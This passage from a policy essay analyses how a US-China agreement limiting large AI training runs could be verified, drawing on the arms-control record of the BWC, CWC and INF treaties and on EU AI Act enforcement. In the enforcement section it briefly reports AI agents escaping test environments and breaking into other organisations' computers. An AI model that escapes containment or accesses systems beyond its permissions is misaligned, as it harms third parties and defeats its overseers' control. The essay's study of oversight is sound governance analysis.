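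Harack and colleagues are more optimistic about verifying rules for data centres, even though they assume that methods will improve quickly and that developers will be able to split training among distant sites with little loss. However, their approach would require monitoring small data centres as well as large ones, which would add many sites and make the agreement harder to negotiate.

### A ban on purposes beside a threshold

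The BWC has kept up with fifty years of biology because it bans agents according to purpose and quantity. An AI agreement could similarly forbid anyone to train a model for certain ends, such as designing biological weapons, however little compute the run takes. The two kinds of rule would cover different cases:

| Training run | Threshold of 10^26 operations | Ban on weapons purposes |
|---|---|---|
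| Large undeclared run for medical research | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Small run to design a biological weapon | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Large declared run with no stated military use | Allowed, with monitoring | Depends on the real purpose |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, uses a similar combination for a different aim. Any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer shows otherwise, and the European Commission can add other models to this category based on their abilities.

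A ban on purposes would share the BWC's problem that intent is hard to prove. Bijl and colleagues note that such a ban also leaves room for disputes about what it covers. When Cuba accused the United States of spreading crop-damaging insects, Denmark and the Netherlands maintained that the BWC did not cover insects. The United States and China could similarly disagree about whether a ban covers a model that finds flaws in software, since its owner might use it to repair systems or to attack them.

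An agreement could reduce this problem by basing inspections on the threshold and on other things inspectors can check, such as undeclared chips, gaps in the records or a refusal to let the trusted cluster repeat a calculation. Inspectors would report these facts, and governments would use them to judge a project's purpose. The ban would give governments grounds to object to a dangerous project below the threshold, though it would rarely lead inspectors to one.

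### Reviews of the science

BWC members hold a review conference about every five years, where they consider scientific developments. Over five years, the compute needed for a given AI ability would fall almost 100-fold at Tadepalli's rate and 100,000-fold at Epoch AI's best guess. An AI agreement would need reviews at least every few months.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already summarises the science, but good summaries would not be enough, because its writers have no authority to change a limit. A standing technical staff could measure how quickly training methods were improving, which would be valuable in itself, since Tadepalli finds that published estimates differ by an order of magnitude. The BWC's support unit has no such task. Wasil and colleagues expect that an AI organisation would also need specialists to interpret tests of models, and suggest that it might attract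 them more easily if it did more than police other people's work.

The staff's findings would also need to take effect without a new consensus each time. Otherwise one government could block every change, as has happened repeatedly in the BWC. The parties could agree in advance that the threshold falls at a set rate every six months unless both vote to keep it, so a government that wanted to delay would have to persuade the other. But a rate set too high would burden harmless projects until the parties corrected it.

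### Duties to pass national law

The BWC requires its members to pass national laws. This requirement could be more useful for AI, because private companies conduct most of the largest training runs and governments can license, inspect and punish companies. An AI agreement could also copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's requirement that every member have a national authority that deals with the international inspectors.

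To avoid a repeat of Biopreparat, an AI agreement would have to cover government laboratories explicitly. It would also have to protect employees who report violations to the joint secretariat, because reporting only to their own government would be useless if that government had ordered the work.

### Reports backed by inspection and fines

Nobody checks the BWC's yearly reports, whereas the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models let the recipient of a report demand more. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, which Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) summarises. The office can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and require a company to reduce risks. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

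According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a company can be fined for giving the office incomplete or misleading answers, or none at all. If the answers are insufficient, or a panel of independent scientists raises an alert about a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model directly and request its source code. Stan (2026) adds in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the powers apply wherever the company is based. The European Commission prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", in which officials and companies try to resolve questions informally.

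Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the first serious use of the system in October. AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments during the summer and broken into other organisations' computers. The Commission asked both companies for details. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in early December the Commission was still assessing their replies and could open formal investigations that month or in January. The companies had disclosed the incidents themselves, so the case does not yet show whether officials can discover something a company is hiding.

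Some lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. An agreement limiting training could not allow such a broad exemption, because a forbidden training run would be over before anyone released the model.

The larger difference from a treaty is that the Commission has legal authority over the companies. They want to sell their products in Europe, and the EU can fine them or restrict their sales if they refuse to cooperate. No institution has that authority over the United States or China. Sales restrictions would not affect a military laboratory that never sells a model, and the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes. European practice could still help an AI agreement, for example by showing which questions to ask developers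 and how officials can test models, but it offers much less guidance on getting a government to open its own laboratories.

### Fact-finding that the accused cannot veto

Under the BWC, a veto in the Security Council can stop an investigation before it begins. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless the organisation's 41-member Executive Council votes to stop it within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority. The accused government would therefore need at least 31 votes to block it.

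Wasil and colleagues count this power among the reasons the chemical inspectorate is effective. No country has ever used it, so it can only have contributed as a deterrent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that governments have not used it even against violators that had a powerful protector.

An agreement between two countries would have no 41-member council to consult, so the United States and China could instead authorise the joint secretariat in advance to investigate whenever certain conditions were met, such as a gap in the records large enough to hide a run of 10^26 operations. Both governments would consent before either was accused, as in Britain's 1970 proposal for suspected biological attacks. An accused government could still refuse to let investigators in, but the other would see that it was breaking a specific obligation.

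Such a procedure would help to establish facts, which the BWC cannot do, but it would not guarantee a response. Investigators found that Syria had used chemical weapons after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and in April 2021 the other members suspended some of its rights. Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria.

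## 2026: Whether rival states would accept AI inspections and answer a breach

Syria relied on Russia's veto to escape punishment by the Security Council. The United States and China have their own vetoes, so the Council could not act against either over a forbidden training run. The two governments would have to settle between themselves first whether to admit inspectors and then how to respond to a breach.

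### How better monitoring could make a deal harder

Daley argues that the familiar problems of verification aggravate one another in AI, so that solving one can worsen the next. The process would go roughly like this:

1. A country fears that monitoring data will reveal more than its compliance, so it restricts what it hands over.
2. The other country becomes less certain that its rival is complying.
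3. Politicians and officials who dislike the agreement cite this uncertainty and demand stricter checks.
4. Stricter checks require more access, which increases the first country's fear of spying.

AI could speed up every step. Software that spots a forbidden run in chip records can also infer secrets from them, such as how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. A rival can store the records and reanalyse them in five years with better software, so a cautious government has to guess what future systems might find.

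If a data centre with 100,000 chips reported its total operations once a year, the figure would reveal little about the laboratory's plans, but a forbidden run could be over long before the report arrived. Daily reports would give useful warning, but they would also show when each run began, how often it broke down and how long the laboratory waited before starting another.

Daley's partial remedy is "filterability", which means the inspected country can check for itself what a monitoring system collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks. Daley cautions that these results do not show the method would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state, and no safeguard can limit what an intelligence service learns from other sources.

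Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification gives an example of how the demand for stricter checks can grow. A country can muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity, which weakens the seismic waves. Opponents of a test ban assumed conditions that would make cheating easier, while supporters stressed how difficult the deception would be and the consequences of being caught. Both sides made real technical arguments, but they could not use science to settle how much risk to accept. Training spread over several sites could cause a similar dispute about AI.

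The INF talks suggest that fear of spying can also lead a government to demand less access. In 1987 the United States dropped its demand to inspect any site it chose once it had to plan for Soviet visits to American contractors. A government that must grant whatever access it requests has a reason to accept some doubt about the other side's compliance. This helps only if the government wants an agreement, since an opponent of the deal can keep demanding access that neither side will grant.

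### What the leading country would lose

Daley points out that a leader in AI that declared its large training runs would lose the advantage of surprise, which could be enormous if a short lead brought a lasting monopoly.

A simple calculation, which is not Daley's, shows how much the size of the lead matters. Suppose that one of the two countries will make a decisive advance in secret unless both declare their runs. Let *p* be a country's chance of getting there first, *V* what it would gain by surprising its rival, and *L* what it would lose if the rival surprised it. If declarations rule out both surprises, the country is better off with the agreement when:

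(1 − p)L > pV

For two equal rivals *p* is 0.5, so both benefit from a deal if a surprise would hurt the loser (*L*) more than it would help the winner (*V*). A country with an 80% chance of being first benefits only if *L* is more than four times *V*, and one with a 90% chance only if *L* is more than nine times *V*. The country that is behind can benefit even if *L* is smaller than *V*. The formula leaves out the cost of monitoring and the secrets it reveals, both of which make a deal less attractive.

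No government knows its own *p*, and one that doubts its lead has more reason to sign. American officials do not sound doubtful about theirs. After the November summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

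### Why 1987 was easier

When Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, the United States had more than 20,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union more than 30,000, by common estimates. The treaty removed missiles that could carry about 3,200 Soviet warheads and 850 American ones, or roughly a tenth of the Soviet total and under 5% of the American one. These figures count three warheads for each SS-20 and one for every other missile. Each country could still destroy the other with its remaining warheads, so a few hidden missiles could not have given either a lasting advantage.

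| | INF Treaty, 1987 | Example AI agreement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Balance between the parties | Each could destroy the other | Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China |
| What the rules cover | A small part of each arsenal | The largest training runs |
| What a cheat could gain | A few extra missiles | Possibly a lead the rival cannot close |
| Use of the inspected equipment | Almost entirely military | Commercial, scientific and military |

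The weaker side may have its own reasons to refuse. China has more than 600 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. That gives Beijing less motive to accept nuclear limits, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains. China could likewise see a cap on training runs as a way to freeze an American lead. An agreement requiring only declarations would let China catch up, and the United States would probably have more runs to declare.

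Washington and Moscow also had START to protect when they settled the CargoScan dispute. New START, the last nuclear arms pact between them, expired in February 2026, and the United States and China have never had such a pact.

### Politics, definitions and early technical work

Panda and McKeon write that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, both at home and between countries, and they expect the same for AI. They still see a strong case for trying. A government that cannot see what its rival is doing tends to plan for the worst, and verification can make such planning less necessary. Daley applies the same worst-case thinking to the inspected country, which has to imagine everything an inspector might learn. Whether a check calms or inflames a rivalry depends on whether it does more to reduce one side's fear of hidden activity or to increase the other's fear of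 exposure.

Panda and McKeon describe definitions and mechanics as "really annoying (and critical)". The disputes over the SS-23's range and the boundaries of Russian biological sites support this view. For AI, the name of the technology is already a problem. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to call it "super intelligence", a term researchers usually reserve for systems far beyond human ability. A treaty that used the term without defining it could cover every chatbot or almost nothing.

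Panda and McKeon argue that technical work should begin even if a political opening seems unlikely, and they propose an exchange among verification experts. Nuclear scientists have held such exchanges before. In 1988, American and Soviet teams measured explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiments. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

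Daley thinks AI cannot wait that long and recommends short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or separate national ones. Laboratories, chipmakers and government agencies would measure what a verification system detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Good results would not guarantee a treaty, as the VEREX experts discovered, but they would make it harder for opponents to invent new engineering objections whenever a deal was close.

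Panda is more sceptical about the wider comparison with nuclear weapons, which he and the political scientist Christopher LaRoche criticised in a *Foreign Affairs* essay. In a podcast, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. The two tasks overlap, because a government that has not required its companies to keep records of their training runs has little to show a foreign inspector.

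Other critics reject the arms control model altogether. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. In its view, countries are competing over computing power, chip factories, talent and energy, and arms control was never meant for that. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes the related objection that AI is a general-purpose technology.

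Both are right that a limit on AI would have a higher economic cost than a limit on missiles, because the same chips are used throughout the economy. Neither point shows that inspectors could not count chips, and the example agreement would not cap training.

### The case that agreement is possible

The optimists emphasize technology more. The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, argues that the biggest obstacle to nuclear limits was that rivals could not trust each other's promises, and that limits became possible once engineers built ways to check those promises. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) argues that similar tools would let the two countries slow AI development without relying on naive trust.

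This account fits the 1970s better than 1987. The first strategic arms agreements depended on satellites, but in 1987 the Soviet Union accepted inspectors well before the X-ray machine at Votkinsk was ready. The political decision came first, and the two governments improved the equipment afterwards.

Cryptography might ease the conflict between openness and secrecy. An article in Lawfare argues that proofs that keep the underlying data hidden would let the United States and China check each other's compliance without giving up their secrets. If such proofs became fast enough for large training runs, they would weaken, but not remove, the link between access and spying that Daley's argument depends on. Even a truthful daily answer to the question "Is a run above the threshold under way?" would reveal when each large run started and finished. Governments would also still have to decide how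 much remaining risk to accept.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also say that governments can limit the development of the most capable AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

Countries without leading AI companies could help make inspections more trustworthy. An inspector from a country with such companies might be lenient with them or use a visit to study their rivals. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) therefore recommends that Australia develop verification methods and contribute to a multilateral body, though it concedes that Beijing would not see an American ally as neutral. Australia has 160 data centres where researchers could test power monitoring under working conditions.

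The article cites the 1996 nuclear test ban treaty as its precedent. After a single state blocked the text in talks that required consensus, Australia took it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it by majority vote, but such a vote cannot bind the countries whose conduct matters most. The treaty has never entered into force because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification is required have not ratified it.

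### Who would judge a breach

Three kinds of body could handle an accusation under the example agreement.

| Body | Who can block a finding | Past performance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral commission | Either government | Agreed on changes to CargoScan within a month, but never settled the 9M729 case | The accused can simply deny the charge |
| Independent inspectorate | No single government, if both consent in advance | Chemical inspectors found that Syria had used banned weapons | Needs access, and cannot punish anyone |
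| Security Council | Any permanent member | Rejected Russia's 2022 request for an investigation within weeks | The United States and China both have vetoes |

A commission is well suited to disputes that both sides want to solve, because engineers can discuss secret equipment in private. An inspectorate would be more useful for a contested accusation. The Security Council might pressure a third country that hosted a secret cluster, but only if neither Washington nor Beijing objected.

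Daley's joint secretariat falls between a commission and an inspectorate. Because the two governments would run it together, they could deadlock over whether to request access to a site unless they had agreed on automatic triggers beforehand. The secretariat would report either what its inspectors found or that the host had turned them away, and each government would decide whether this was a breach.

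Speed matters as much as fairness. To stop a forbidden run, the parties need:

time to notice + time to establish the facts + time to respond < length of the run

A secret run of 10^26 operations on 50,000 H100s takes about 58 days. If monitors notice it after 20 days, inspectors report ten days later and governments act within another five, the response comes on day 35, when the run is about 60% complete. With 100,000 chips, the run would have finished on day 29. Daley therefore wants evidence that arrives during training and a rapid procedure for challenges.

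### Responses agreed in advance

The INF Treaty gave a dissatisfied party few options between complaining and withdrawing. Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as more intensive inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. The parties could match these to the strength of the evidence. Missing records might lead to extra visits to one site, and if an operator refused a visit, it might have to switch off the chips there until inspectors arrived. Because false alarms are likely, the early steps should be easy to reverse.

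Trade penalties would depend on how much trade remained, and Washington can hardly threaten to withhold chips that it already withholds or that China does not want. According to AsiaOne, the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, the company's second tier, and Bessent said Chinese buyers had ordered few of them. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power.

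The United States could offer to relax its chip export controls in return for China's compliance, and to restore them after a breach. But each chip sold under such a deal would add to what China could use for a secret training run, so accurate counting of chips would become more important.

Once a training run is finished, no response can undo it, because the owner can copy the model. The other country could stop declaring its own runs, much as the United States regained the right to build missiles when it left the INF Treaty, but then neither country would have warning of the other's runs. Or the agreement could let the other country immediately do a run of the same size. This might restore the balance, but it would defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to slow AI development.

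### What governments and companies had accepted by December 2026

The American and Chinese governments had promised to talk about AI and to keep humans involved in some decisions, but they had not agreed to inspections or to any limit on training.

The earliest relevant commitment between the United States and China dates from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (AI Safety in China, 2026) described this as a chance to end a two-year freeze in direct contacts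 on AI safety.

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi established a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A government could therefore keep an incident quiet without breaking any clear rule.

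Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Bessent described their agreement on military AI in two ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first version clearly covers a drone choosing a target. Even a precise rule would be hard to check, because a government could show inspectors a weapon that waits for human approval and later remove that step with a software update.

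Russia joined the United States and China in a separate declaration the same day. Negotiators had been discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026). The leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Vladimir Putin said the text would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

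| Commitment in 2026 | What another government could check |
|---|---|
| US-China dialogue | Whether the meetings take place |
| US-China incident channel | Whether the other side answers, but not whether it reports everything |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Very little without access to weapons and their software |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Nothing until the two governments define them |
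| Three-way declaration on nuclear risks | Whether talks take place |

Wider initiatives have gone no further. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, briefed the Security Council on AI and international security on 23 September, but the briefing created no obligations. On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The call promises outside testing only "where appropriate", and neither the United States nor China signed it. On 23 November Guterres called on governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight.

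Companies have shown more interest in verification than governments have. On 28 July, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic has agreed with the Australian government to conduct joint safety evaluations with the country's AI Safety Institute. Officials can learn from these evaluations about a model the company shows them, but the evaluations do not account for all the company's training runs.

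The American government is wary of global AI governance. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These statements do not rule out the example agreement, because a treaty between two countries need not involve global governance. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, with import duties and the tariff truce still to settle.
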